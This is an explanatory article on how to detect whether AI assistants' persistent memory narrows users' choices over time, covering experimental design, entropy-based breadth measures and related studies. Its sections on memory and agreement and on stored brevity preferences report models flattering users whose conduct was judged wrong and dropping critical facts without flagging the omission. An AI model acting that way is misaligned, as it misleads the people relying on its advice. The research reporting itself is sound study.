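# How to Detect Whether AI Assistants Narrow People's Choices Over Time

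## What narrowing means and what it must be compared with

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps from earlier sessions and uses in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some form of it, which spares people from explaining themselves again in every chat. But an assistant that bases its suggestions on past choices could also reduce the range of things its user chooses, too gradually for a short test to detect. Researchers have looked for a similar effect since the 2000s in recommender systems, the software that suggests products, songs and films on sites such as Amazon and Netflix. Most of the methods for detecting it come from that work.

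A hypothetical user, Ruth, has an assistant that stores the restaurants she liked, the films she finished and the things she bought. One January she ate at nine kinds of restaurant. The next January she ate at six, most of them on the assistant's suggestion. The assistant's memory may have narrowed her choices, but she also moved house that year, had less money, and may have learned what she likes. To tell whether the memory was responsible, we would need to compare her records with what she would have eaten over the same twelve months with an assistant that remembered nothing, and no record of that exists.

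### Narrowing and convergence

Breadth is how widely one person's choices spread over the available kinds of option in a given period, and narrowing is a fall in that breadth over time. Ruth's choices have narrowed, whatever the cause. The term is neutral, so it also applies to someone who tries nine cuisines and settles happily on two. Convergence means that different people's choices become more alike, and it can happen with or without narrowing.

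Suppose four diners each eat at only one kind of restaurant, the first at A, the second at B, the third at C and the fourth at D. Their assistants then recommend A and B to all of them, and after a while each diner divides her meals equally between the two. Each now eats at two kinds of restaurant instead of one, but the four diners, who had no restaurant in common, now eat identically. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, found a milder version of this in a simulated market. With a recommender that gave popular products less weight, the simulated consumers bought a greater number of different products, while total sales became slightly more concentrated. The Gini coefficient of sales rose from 0.72 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 means all products sell equally and a value close to 1 means a few products take almost all sales.

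In the opposite case, four diners each start by spreading their meals evenly over restaurants of kinds A, B, C and D, and over a year one settles on A, one on B, one on C and one on D. Each has gone from four kinds to one, the most narrowing possible, and their choices no longer overlap. Each kind of restaurant still serves a quarter of all meals, so a company that tracked only each kind's total sales would see no change.

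Which pattern appears can depend on the catalogue. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated 24 months of consumption, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. In both cases, the average user's consumption became more uneven over time. Amazon shoppers also came to share more items with one another, but the overlap among Last.fm listeners, who had a far larger and more scattered catalogue, hardly changed and, if anything, fell.

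A study of narrowing therefore has to measure each person's breadth first, for instance by choice entropy (a score for how widely choices spread over categories), and then average the results. Evidence that an assistant's users are growing alike shows convergence, but it does not show whether Ruth's own choices have narrowed. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which classified 144 articles, notes that people who write about social media often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, though the survey itself treats a filter bubble as something that happens to a person and an echo chamber as something that happens to a group.

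### How assistants remember, and who writes the memory

A current assistant's memory is mostly text stored outside the model. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this external memory, in contrast to information in the model's weights. Software writes and stores the text, and later puts the relevant parts into the prompt, which the model reads before it answers.

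Products differ in what they store. ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of separate entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes its successor, a background process that reads across many conversations and writes a profile. The process revises the profile over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details the software can still use. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a set of separate topics that Claude adds to during a chat. The feature is on by default for individual users and off for Team and Enterprise customers. If the user allows it, Gemini can draw on Gmail and Google Photos as well as its own chats,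 and Google also lists saved data from Maps, Shopping and YouTube among Gemini's sources.

Suppose Ruth asks where she should eat tonight. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that if someone once said she likes Thai food, ChatGPT may take this into account when she asks what to have for lunch. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes how Gemini looks up past restaurant reservations before it draws up a list for a trip, and admits that the model sometimes relies too much on a known interest, which Google calls "tunnel vision". Memory can also affect which options are found before any are ranked. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use a person's location or dietary preferences to write a web search query. If it does, Ruth may never see some places that a plainer query would have returned.

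Users write very little of this memory themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, most of them in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under the EU's data-protection law and donated it. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, about 4%, and ChatGPT had made the other 96% of entries unasked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a similar method on 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched for trigger phrases in several languages, allowing for typing errors, and found that 95.36% of the updates followed no command.

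Matching words is a crude test because it misses requests that use none of the listed phrases and can mistake a casual "do you remember" for an instruction. But the results from two samples on different continents were within a percentage point of each other, and the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Both studies cover the older list of saved entries, and the newer background profile depends even less on requests. Entries saved without a request can still be accurate. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries rested directly on what the user had told ChatGPT. If memory narrows people's choices, it may well do so through an accurate record.

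This authorship causes two difficulties for researchers. Ruth cannot reliably report what her assistant has stored, so the researcher needs logs, but Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's current data export no longer seems to include the memory entries. Memory also grows with use, so the people with the most restaurant entries will tend to be those who talk most about restaurants. Comparing users who have many entries with users who have few would therefore largely compare enthusiasts with everyone else.

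### The counterfactual

The effect of the assistant's memory on Ruth is the difference between her breadth at the end of the year and what her breadth would have been if the same assistant had kept no memory over the same months. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, because Ruth lived the year only once.

A before-and-after comparison puts her own past in its place. What it then measures is a sum:

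*change in breadth = effect of memory + change that would have happened without memory*

Ruth lost three kinds of restaurant, but that before-and-after change doesn't show what effect memory had. If she would have lost two without memory, then memory caused the loss of one more. If she would have lost four, then memory left her with a broader range than she would otherwise have had, even though her range shrank.

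The second term is probably seldom zero. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a model to explain an earlier finding that users consume increasingly similar items over time even without recommendations. In its simulations, recommendation counteracts this drift but makes users more like one another. In the simulations of Barlacchi and colleagues, breadth fell even in the runs where nobody followed a recommendation. This is partly a result of the model's design, because 40% of the options that simulated users considered when choosing for themselves came from their own most frequent past choices. That is a plausible assumption about people, but it was not measured.

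Random assignment provides a substitute for the missing year. Researchers can randomly give memory to some of several thousand users, withhold it from the rest, and measure everyone over the same months. Some people in each group will move house or run short of money, but on average this will happen equally in both groups. The second term in the sum is therefore the same for both, apart from chance differences, so subtracting one group's average change from the other's removes it and leaves the average effect of memory. The experiment cannot show whether Ruth herself was affected, and an average near zero could conceal some users whose choices narrowed and others whose choices broadened.

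Pappalardo and colleagues warn that people in such experiments influence one another. Suppose Ruth is in the group whose assistants have no memory, but she often dines with a friend whose assistant has it. The friend's assistant then picks the restaurant for both of them. Such contact usually makes the two groups more alike, so the effect looks smaller than it is. The survey also notes that platforms run controlled experiments all the time but restrict outside researchers' access to the results.

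### Three comparisons

Comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't measures the combined effect of everything the assistant does. That is useful to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Even an assistant without memory might widen Ruth's range by naming places she had never heard of, or it might send the whole town to the same well-reviewed bistro.

To isolate the effect of memory, both groups must have the same assistant and differ only in whether it remembers. ChatGPT can draw on saved entries, past chats and connected apps. Claude has one switch for memory and another for searching old chats, and pausing its memory keeps the stored topics while resetting deletes them. The group without memory must also be unable to search old chats, because that search is a form of memory. Comparing people who turned memory off with people who left it on is not enough, because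 those who turn it off are likely to differ in other ways, perhaps including how much they like variety.

Comparing long with short exposure is meant to show whether an effect grows. On its own, this comparison has the same flaw as the before-and-after design. It also has a selection problem, because people who have used an assistant for two years are the kind of people who stay that long, and they may differ from newer users in other ways. The remedy is to compare users with and without memory at each length of exposure and see whether the gap between them widens.

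These answers can conflict, as simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues show. They varied the share of choices in which users took a recommendation, from none to all. After 24 months, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had broader consumption, yet breadth fell over time at every fixed level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in breadth is illusory, which is right if the question is whether heavy users broaden over time. But breadth fell along a similar path when nobody took any recommendations, so following them cannot explain the fall. The simulated recommenders left Last.fm listeners with broader consumption than they would have had otherwise, at least on this measure. An analyst who tracked only the heavy users would have seen steady narrowing and wrongly attributed it to the recommendations.

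### Why a two-week test misses a slow effect

Suppose memory reduces breadth by 1% a month. After a year, users with memory are about 11% narrower than users without it. After two weeks, the difference is about half a percent. The number of people a test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it must detect, so the two-week test would need roughly 500 times as many people as the one-year test, even if breadth were equally easy to measure in both. Breadth is harder to measure over two weeks because each person makes fewer choices. Ruth eats out twice a week, so she makes four choices in two weeks, too few to show whether she likes four cuisines or nine.

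A new user's memory also starts out nearly empty. In Dash and colleagues' sample, people with any memory entries had about 32 each, and the study admitted only people with at least 90 days of active use. If entries accumulate at an even pace, that is at most five in two weeks, across all subjects. ChatGPT can build a memory from a long-standing user's old chats once she switches the feature on, but even then, two weeks leave little time for her new choices to enter the memory and influence the next suggestions.

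Evaluators can also miss an effect because they don't score it. OpenAI says good memory should carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current. An evaluator can grade each aim from a single answer, for example by checking whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. An assistant could pass all three tests every day for a year while Ruth went from nine kinds of restaurant to six.

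## How memory could narrow choices, step by step

Suppose Ruth eats Thai food three times in a month, and her assistant saves a note that she likes it. The next time she asks where to eat, the assistant suggests more Thai restaurants than it would have without the note. She goes to one of them, and the assistant records that meal too and uses it for its next suggestion. The suspected mechanism is a loop in which the user's choices enter memory, memory changes what the assistant offers or picks, the user accepts some of it, and those accepted choices also enter memory.

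If any step fails, the loop stops. An assistant might store Ruth's address but not her tastes, store her tastes but not use them, or recommend Thai food without changing where she eats. Researchers have studied the first two steps closely, mostly by examining what models write, but they know much less about what people then do.

### Choices become memory

If this step holds, memory should contain tastes, and a single request should sometimes create an entry. Both are true of ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the entries they collected described something about the user's mind. Of those, 73% recorded what they call desires, meaning preferences, wishes and goals, so desires appeared in nearly four in ten of all entries. Passing emotions were much rarer.

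One participant asked ChatGPT to "Give me bands like Nirvana", and it stored the sentence "User likes Nirvana." The inference is reasonable, but it leaves out that the user was looking for other bands. Memories like this also record what a person likes without recording how varied their tastes are. Someone who likes Nirvana and forty other bands gets the same sentence as someone who likes only Nirvana.

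### Memory changes what the assistant offers

The direct test of this step is to ask a model the same question with and without memory. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemBubble*, using 1,000 cases built from real conversations. Each case pairs a preference a user had expressed with a question from the same category but about a different situation. If a user preferred Python for one kind of program, the question might be which language to use for another kind. Python would be one of several sensible answers.

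The researchers asked each of six models every question ten times, grouped equivalent answers, and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy was about 34% lower on average with memory. All ten answers fell into one group in about 6% of cases without memory and about 34% with it. People rarely ask an assistant the same question ten times in a row, but Ruth asks where to eat every week. If the same pattern holds for her, she would hear the same answer more often with memory.

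Entropy did not fall on average when the models received the user's whole history instead of a stored memory, even though both contained the preference. A memory system gives the model only a few relevant items, so the preference stands out more. Adding unrelated conversations to the history weakened the effect of memory. With one system, A-Mem, memory reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten by 1.39 when the history held only the conversation about the preference, and by 0.54 when the researchers started with 100 other conversations. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how a product selects and presents stored information.

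A narrower set of answers is a loss only if the missing ones would have been useful to the person asking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loss in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice, pooled everything the models suggested for each request, and marked which suggestions would be useful to which user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without personal information, 66% with memories retrieved from invented past chats, and 34% with a user profile. All 13 models mentioned fewer useful options with either kind of personal information, though GPT-5.4-mini mentioned only slightly fewer with retrieved memories.

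The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In the same paper, a regression on a sample of 800 records estimates falls of only about 5.5 percentage points for a profile and 2.5 for retrieved memory. The user may also want some of the omissions, since a person who asks for advice may prefer four well-chosen options to fifteen.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a gift for a cat and drifted towards party ideas because the user's stored preferences included words such as "reunion" and "lively". Better models may not solve this problem, since more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences in one of the paper's tests. The paper's hypothesis is that they pay closer attention to everything in the prompt.

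Memory can also remove options when it stores only a preference about how answers are written. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday decisions about health, money, law and safety, each with a list of facts the user needed to know. The only difference between conditions was one stored line saying, in effect, that the user prefers short, simple answers. With neutral memory, between 4% and 16% of answers left out at least one critical fact, depending on the model. The extra line raised that share for every model, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected, and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most affected. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

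Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take two young children to Edinburgh by train or by plane. With neutral memory, the models almost never chose for the user. With the stored line about length, Gemini named one option without setting out the trade-off in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The models applied the user's preference about length to the number of alternatives. An experiment that deleted only tastes from memory would therefore not prevent this narrowing.

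Much of the damage comes from shorter answers. Across the kinds of stored note that Cahyono analysed, answers missed a critical fact 14 percentage points more often, but only 3 points more often when compared with answers of the same length. The five models were inexpensive, other models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, and Cahyono was the only human who reviewed the scenarios.

### Memory and agreement

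People often ask an assistant what it thinks of a choice they have half made. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how memory affects the reply. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending it an average of 90 queries each. They then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

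Profiles raised the rate of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. In the three models that reacted to profiles, the full conversations had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points. As in Tan and colleagues' study, the distilled profile changed the answers far more than the raw history did, but it came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for part of the difference. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations also raised agreement, by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the user.

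In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that heavy users may find themselves in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The experiment did not test whether anyone could escape, and agreeing with users does not necessarily narrow their choices. An assistant that approves of whatever Ruth proposes will approve of both her fourth Thai dinner this month and her plan to try the new Ethiopian restaurant. Its agreement would narrow her choices only if she mostly proposes familiar things or needs someone to talk her out of them.

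### Agents that choose for the user

When an assistant books a restaurant table itself, the user has no suggestion to accept or refuse. Researchers have measured how such agents affect the breadth of choices on Facebook pages and in a catalogue of films, books and podcasts.

The Facebook test used records of 1,000 American users from 2007 to 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 pages the person already followed and arranged them in 50 pairs. Two agents built on GPT-4o then each picked one page from every pair. The generic agent knew nothing about the user. The personalized agent was given a description that included ten other pages the user followed and a 20-line summary of their status updates, and was asked which page this person would prefer. The researchers compared both agents with a random pick from each pair, and measured breadth by choice entropy across categories such as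 music, television and business.

Breadth fell by d = 0.31 with the personalized agent and d = 0.21 with the generic one, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The generic agent steered people more strongly towards popular pages, which made their choices less distinctive. The personalized agent therefore narrowed choices more than the generic one but caused less convergence.

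This result is weaker than it looks. The agent without any personal information produced about two thirds of the fall, so memory can account for at most the remaining third. Both agents could pick only from pages the user had already chosen, so neither could introduce anything new. A random pick also differs from what a person would have done, because anyone who selects half of their own pages by preference will probably end up with a less even mixture.

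The catalogue test allows a fairer comparison, because people chose from the same list as the agents. Its 348 participants each picked at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from lists of 150, making 12,097 choices in total. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for each person. People's choices were narrower than random ones by d = 0.41 on topics, a larger gap than for either agent in the Facebook test.

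The participants had also provided their ChatGPT histories, and a model turned each person's messages into a 20-line description. One agent received this description, which is similar to the profile in a commercial assistant's memory. Another received the person's own picks from the same catalogue, a third received both, and a fourth received nothing. Each agent chose its items in two ways, all at once and one at a time. The table shows how much broader (+) or narrower (−) the agents' choices were than the person's own, in units of d. "Topics" is choice entropy across genres, and "content" is how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed from one another.

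| What the agent knew | Topics, all at once | Topics, one at a time | Content, all at once | Content, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | +0.29 | −0.80 | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Description from ChatGPT messages | −0.02* | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| The person's own picks | −0.04* | −1.58 | −0.29 | −1.04 |
| Both | −0.02* | −0.83 | +0.03* | −0.65 |

\* Not distinguishable from zero.

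Among the agents that chose everything at once, the one with the ChatGPT description covered as many topics as the person did, with slightly more similar content. Someone who handed their choices to it would hardly notice a difference in range. But the same agent without the description chose more broadly than people do. Adding this personal information reduced breadth by d = 0.31 on topics and 0.47 on content, which cancelled the extra breadth the user would otherwise have had.

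When the agents chose one item at a time, the result for topics reversed: the agent with the description chose a broader range of topics than the agent without one (d = 0.64), though its choices were still narrower in content. An agent that picks one item at a time with no information about the person has no record of its earlier picks, so after four dramas it may well pick a fifth. A description of the person at least suggests other kinds of items to pick. Memory can therefore broaden or narrow choices depending on a design decision unrelated to memory, and we may learn little about one product from a study of another.

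### What people accept

The loop works only if people follow the suggestions. The limited evidence suggests that people are harder to influence than models.

In the catalogue test, people chose from lists in one of three orders: random, ranked by general appeal, or ranked by a model that had read their personal description. This was the only part of the experiment in which a personal profile could influence a human choice. The order made no detectable difference to the breadth of what people picked, on either measure, though those who saw the personal ranking picked somewhat more popular titles than those who saw a random order.

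But all 150 titles stayed on the screen, and people could scroll past the ones at the top. When Ruth asks a chatbot where to eat, it may name three places, and she would have to ask again to hear of a fourth. An experiment closer to daily use would give people short lists that a chatbot wrote with and without memory, and record what they chose and how often they asked for more.

Cahyono tried a cheaper substitute in which GPT-6 Luna played the user and stated a plan after reading each answer. The share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23% whatever the memory contained, even when the answers left out critical facts. A capable reader fills such gaps from its own knowledge. Ruth may do the same for restaurants she knows about, but she can't for ones she has never heard of.

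### Accepted choices return to memory

The last step turns a one-off bias into a process that could grow. Some invented numbers show what it requires. Suppose Ruth, left to herself, has 40% of her meals at her favourite kind of restaurant, and that she follows the assistant for half of her meals. Let *s* be the share of all her meals that go to the favourite, *p* the share she would choose unaided, *a* the share of meals for which she follows the assistant, and *m* the factor by which the assistant exaggerates her record. Then, from one month to the next:

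*s (next month) = (1 − a) × p + a × m × s (this month)*

If the assistant suggests the favourite exactly as often as her record shows it, *m* is 1 and *s* stays at 40%, so a loop that only mirrors a person doesn't narrow their choices. If the assistant suggests it 1.5 times as often as her record shows, *m* is 1.5, and the favourite's share of her meals rises to 50% in the first month, 57.5% in the second and 63% in the third. By the fifth month, every suggestion is for the favourite and its share is 70%. With the same *m* but a memory frozen at the starting record, the share would have risen to 50% and stayed there.

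Tests with fixed histories, like the one by Tan and colleagues, can detect the rise to 50% but not the rise from 50% to 70%. The result also depends strongly on how often Ruth follows the assistant. If she does so for only a quarter of her meals, the same exaggeration raises the figure to 48% at most.

The closest thing to a closed loop in the experiments is the catalogue agent that knew the person's own picks and chose one item at a time. The researchers added each new pick to its list before it made the next one, and its choices were by far the narrowest, at d = −1.58 on topics. The experiments don't show how much of this narrowing came from the feedback. When the agents switched from choosing all at once to choosing one at a time, breadth on topics fell by d = 1.53 for this agent, but it also fell by 1.09 for the agent that knew nothing and received no feedback. It fell by only 0.81 for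 the agent that had both kinds of information and also received its own new picks. To isolate the feedback, the researchers would have needed an agent that chose one item at a time but whose list of past picks never grew.

In records from real users, Dash and colleagues compared the wording of memory entries with the user's messages, and found more overlap when they added memories from earlier conversations to the comparison. They suggest that old memories may shape new ones, but this is only a hint, because adding more text to a comparison tends to increase the overlap anyway.

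Theory gives some reason to expect the narrowing to grow over time. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses recommenders that companies retrain on logs of choices made by AI agents. In its model, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the log still comes from people's own choices. Retraining a model is different from adding a line to one user's memory, but the same reasoning applies. As places the assistant chose make up more of Ruth's record, the record contains less information about Ruth herself. Recommender researchers have simulated such feedback loops for years, and *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses a distinction between users' interests reinforcing themselves and a system narrowing what it shows them.

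### How memory could preserve or widen variety

An assistant that remembers nothing gives everyone much the same advice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. It takes this as a sign that models trained on pooled preferences suppress variety, but accepts that unlimited personalization could trap people in their existing views. It therefore proposes personalization with explicit requirements for diversity.

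*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) states the argument mathematically. It represents each author's style as a set of proportions, such as how often the author uses certain words or constructions. Authors drift towards the style of the model that helps them write, and the model learns from what they write. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly authors conform to the model. Another, ρ, measures how much each author's model learns from that author alone instead of from everyone.

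If all authors conform equally and share one model, the final difference between any two of them is (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles. With personalized models, it is (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) times that difference. If λ is one half, a shared model leaves half of the original difference between two authors. A model that puts two thirds of its weight on its own author leaves three quarters, and a fully personal one leaves all of it. In simulations with 100 authors, where conformity varied from person to person, the average difference between authors rose from 0.057 with no personalization to 0.171 with full personalization.

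These are differences between people, and preserving them does not preserve each person's breadth. If anything, the equations suggest that it reduces that breadth. Each author ends up with a mixture of their own preferred style and the population's average style, and personalization reduces the share of the average. When people specialize in different things, the average is more varied than an individual's style, so the authors who keep the most of their own style have the narrowest range. The agents that chose all their items at once showed the same trade-off. Without personal information, they made people more alike but broadened each person's choices.

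There is a better case that memory can add variety within one person's choices. To suggest something unfamiliar, an assistant has to know what is familiar. Without memory, it may recommend a restaurant that Ruth has visited a dozen times as something new. In the catalogue test, agents that had the ChatGPT description and made all their choices at once picked less popular titles than people picked for themselves (d = 0.74), while covering just as many topics. People would presumably not have come across some of those titles on their own. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, three of the six models gave more varied answers with the user's full history than with no history.

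The instructions in these experiments also favoured narrowing. The prompts told the personalized catalogue agents to recommend what the person would enjoy or what best matched their preferences, and the agents did so. The same record could also help an assistant find good films of a kind the person has never tried, if its makers, or Ruth herself, asked for them. None of the agents received that instruction, so the results show only what happens when an assistant uses memory to match a person's tastes.

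## Measuring the breadth of a person's choices

Ruth went from nine kinds of restaurant to six, but this count doesn't reflect how often she visited each. Someone who eats Thai food nineteen times and Italian food once has the same count, two, as someone who eats each ten times. Studies of breadth therefore often use choice entropy, which depends on the proportion of choices that go to each kind.

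### Choice entropy and the effective number of categories

To calculate it, a researcher sorts a person's choices into categories and works out the share *p* that falls in each. Choice entropy is then

*H = −Σ p ln p*

where Σ stands for the sum over all categories and ln is the natural logarithm. *H* is 0 when every choice falls in one category. It reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when the choices spread evenly over *K* categories.

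Suppose Ruth eats out 20 times in ten weeks: 6 Thai meals, 5 Italian, 4 Indian, 3 Mexican and 2 Greek. The shares run from 0.30 to 0.10, the five terms are 0.36, 0.35, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.23, and *H* is 1.54. A year later she again eats out 20 times in ten weeks, but the split is 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and *H* falls to 1.16.

Entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of categories, exp(*H*), which is the number of equally used categories that would give the same entropy. Ruth's falls from 4.7 (an entropy of 1.54) to 3.2. She still visits all five kinds of restaurant, so a simple count of kinds would not show the change.

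Converting entropy to an effective number also matters when reporting percentage changes. In *Entropy and diversity*, an article for ecologists, Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but its entropy is only a third higher. In Ruth's case, entropy fell by 25% and the effective number by 32%. When entropy is low, the percentage fall in entropy can instead overstate the loss of diversity. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations lowered the average entropy of listeners' podcast categories by 11.51%. That was a fall of 0.07, or only about 7% fewer effective categories.

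Some researchers divide *H* by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Facebook and catalogue tests of AI agents, does this because some users follow pages in more categories than others. In a study of one person over time, the maximum has to stay fixed, or the score can rise when the person's choices narrow. If Ruth went from eating five kinds of meal to eating ten Thai meals and ten Italian ones, dividing by the maximum for two categories would raise her score from 0.96 to 1.

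Entropy is one member of a family of measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare choices:

*D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))*

The order *q* can be any number from 0 upwards. The formula does not work at exactly 1, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches exp(*H*). All the members are effective numbers, so they are easy to compare:

| Order *q* | What it reflects | Ruth, first ten weeks | Ruth, a year later |
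|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of kinds, however rare | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Every kind in proportion to its share | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Mostly the frequent kinds | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| ∞ | Only the most frequent kind | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The same change can raise the effective number at some orders and lower it at others. *Measuring diversity*, by Leinster and Cobbold, plots the effective number of coral species on a Caribbean reef across the full range of orders. Between 1996 and 2005 the reef lost three species, but its effective number rose by two or three at every order from 1 upwards because the remaining species had become more equal in abundance. Similarly, if Ruth gave up three cuisines she hardly ever ate and divided her meals more equally among the rest, her effective number could rise at those orders even though she ate fewer cuisines.

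With so many measures available, researchers can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of these measures, recommends using all the orders together to reduce this risk. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) ask for at least orders 0, 1 and 2.

### Fewer choices look like narrower choices

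Suppose Ruth also listens to podcasts in five categories, and her tastes are divided among them in the same shares as her first set of meals, from 0.30 down to 0.10. She plays 40 episodes in March but only 10 in April, when she is busy. Her measured entropy will probably fall even though her tastes haven't changed.

The reason is that a small sample is uneven by chance. Ten episodes may include five from her favourite category and none from her least favourite. In the extreme case of a single episode, entropy is always 0, whatever her tastes. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from observed shares is never too high on average, and that for *K* categories and *N* choices it is too low by roughly

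*(K − 1) / 2N*

With five categories, the shortfall is 4/80 = 0.05 for 40 episodes and 4/20 = 0.20 for 10. Ruth's entropy therefore appears to fall by 0.15, equivalent to losing 14% of her effective categories. The formula is an approximation, and the exact figure for these shares is about 0.18.

A busy month, a holiday or a price rise can look like narrowing because it changes how many choices a person makes. An assistant's memory could also distort the measurement. If memory makes the assistant more useful and people make more choices through it, their measured breadth will rise even if their tastes stay the same. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because the two groups would then differ in how many choices they make.

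People who make no choices raise a related problem. In the Spotify experiment, personalization increased the number of people who streamed any podcast by 36%. Non-listeners have an entropy of 0, so each new listener could only raise the average. Average entropy rose by 21.16% across all users, mostly because of these new listeners. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it was 11.51% lower with personalization, but this comparison is between groups with different members, because some people in the personalized group would not have listened otherwise. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that personalization lowered their entropy by 0.07.

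The simplest remedy for small samples is to add the missing entropy back. The Miller–Madow correction adds (*K* − 1)/2*N* to the measured entropy, where *K* is usually the number of categories that appear in the sample. A small sample can miss some categories, which makes the correction too small. In ten episodes, Ruth would on average play only 4.3 of her five categories, so the correction would only shrink her false fall from 0.18 to about 0.07. A more exact correction would require the person's true shares, as *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) points out, but those are what the researcher is trying to find.

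The correction also needs a lot of data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives an error bound for it that applies once there are at least 15 times as many choices as categories. For five kinds of restaurant, that means 75 meals, which would take Ruth about nine months. Newer estimators are designed to adjust for categories the sample has missed. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) proposes one and still uses Miller–Madow as a baseline. With only ten episodes, no estimator can show whether Ruth has given up a category or just happened not to choose it.

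Rarefaction makes the samples the same size, so the researcher doesn't need to correct either figure. The researcher draws 10 of Ruth's 40 March episodes at random, calculates the entropy, repeats this many times, and compares the average with the entropy of April's 10 episodes. Both figures are too low, but by the same amount if her tastes haven't changed. The researcher can also report how many categories a random sample of fixed size would contain, which *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* lists as an unbiased measure. Five of Ruth's meals chosen at random would have covered an average of 3.4 kinds of restaurant in the first ten weeks and 2.7 a year later.

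Rarefaction works poorly when one month has few choices, because it cuts every month's sample to the size of the smallest. If Ruth makes only three choices in August, the researcher must either drop August or cut every other month to three choices, and with samples that small even large differences in breadth almost disappear. The researcher can instead compare samples that are equally complete, meaning that they cover the same estimated share of the person's repertoire. Chao and colleagues describe both methods and give an example in which the two methods produce inconsistent patterns for entropy.

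A researcher can also use a measure of higher order. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* describes the number of categories as highly dependent on sample size, the entropy measure as moderately dependent, and the measure of order 2 as only weakly dependent. The order 2 measure is less dependent because it gives little weight to rare choices, so it will be slow to reflect narrowing that begins with a rare choice, such as the Greek restaurant Ruth visits twice in ten weeks.

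### Categories can reverse the result

In one month, Ruth eats three meals each at Thai, Vietnamese, Japanese and Korean restaurants. A year later, she eats four each at Thai, Italian and Ethiopian ones. Her effective number of cuisines has fallen from 4 to 3, but her effective number of continents has risen from 1 to 3. The entropy formula gives no basis for choosing between these results, because it treats any two categories as completely different, however alike they are.

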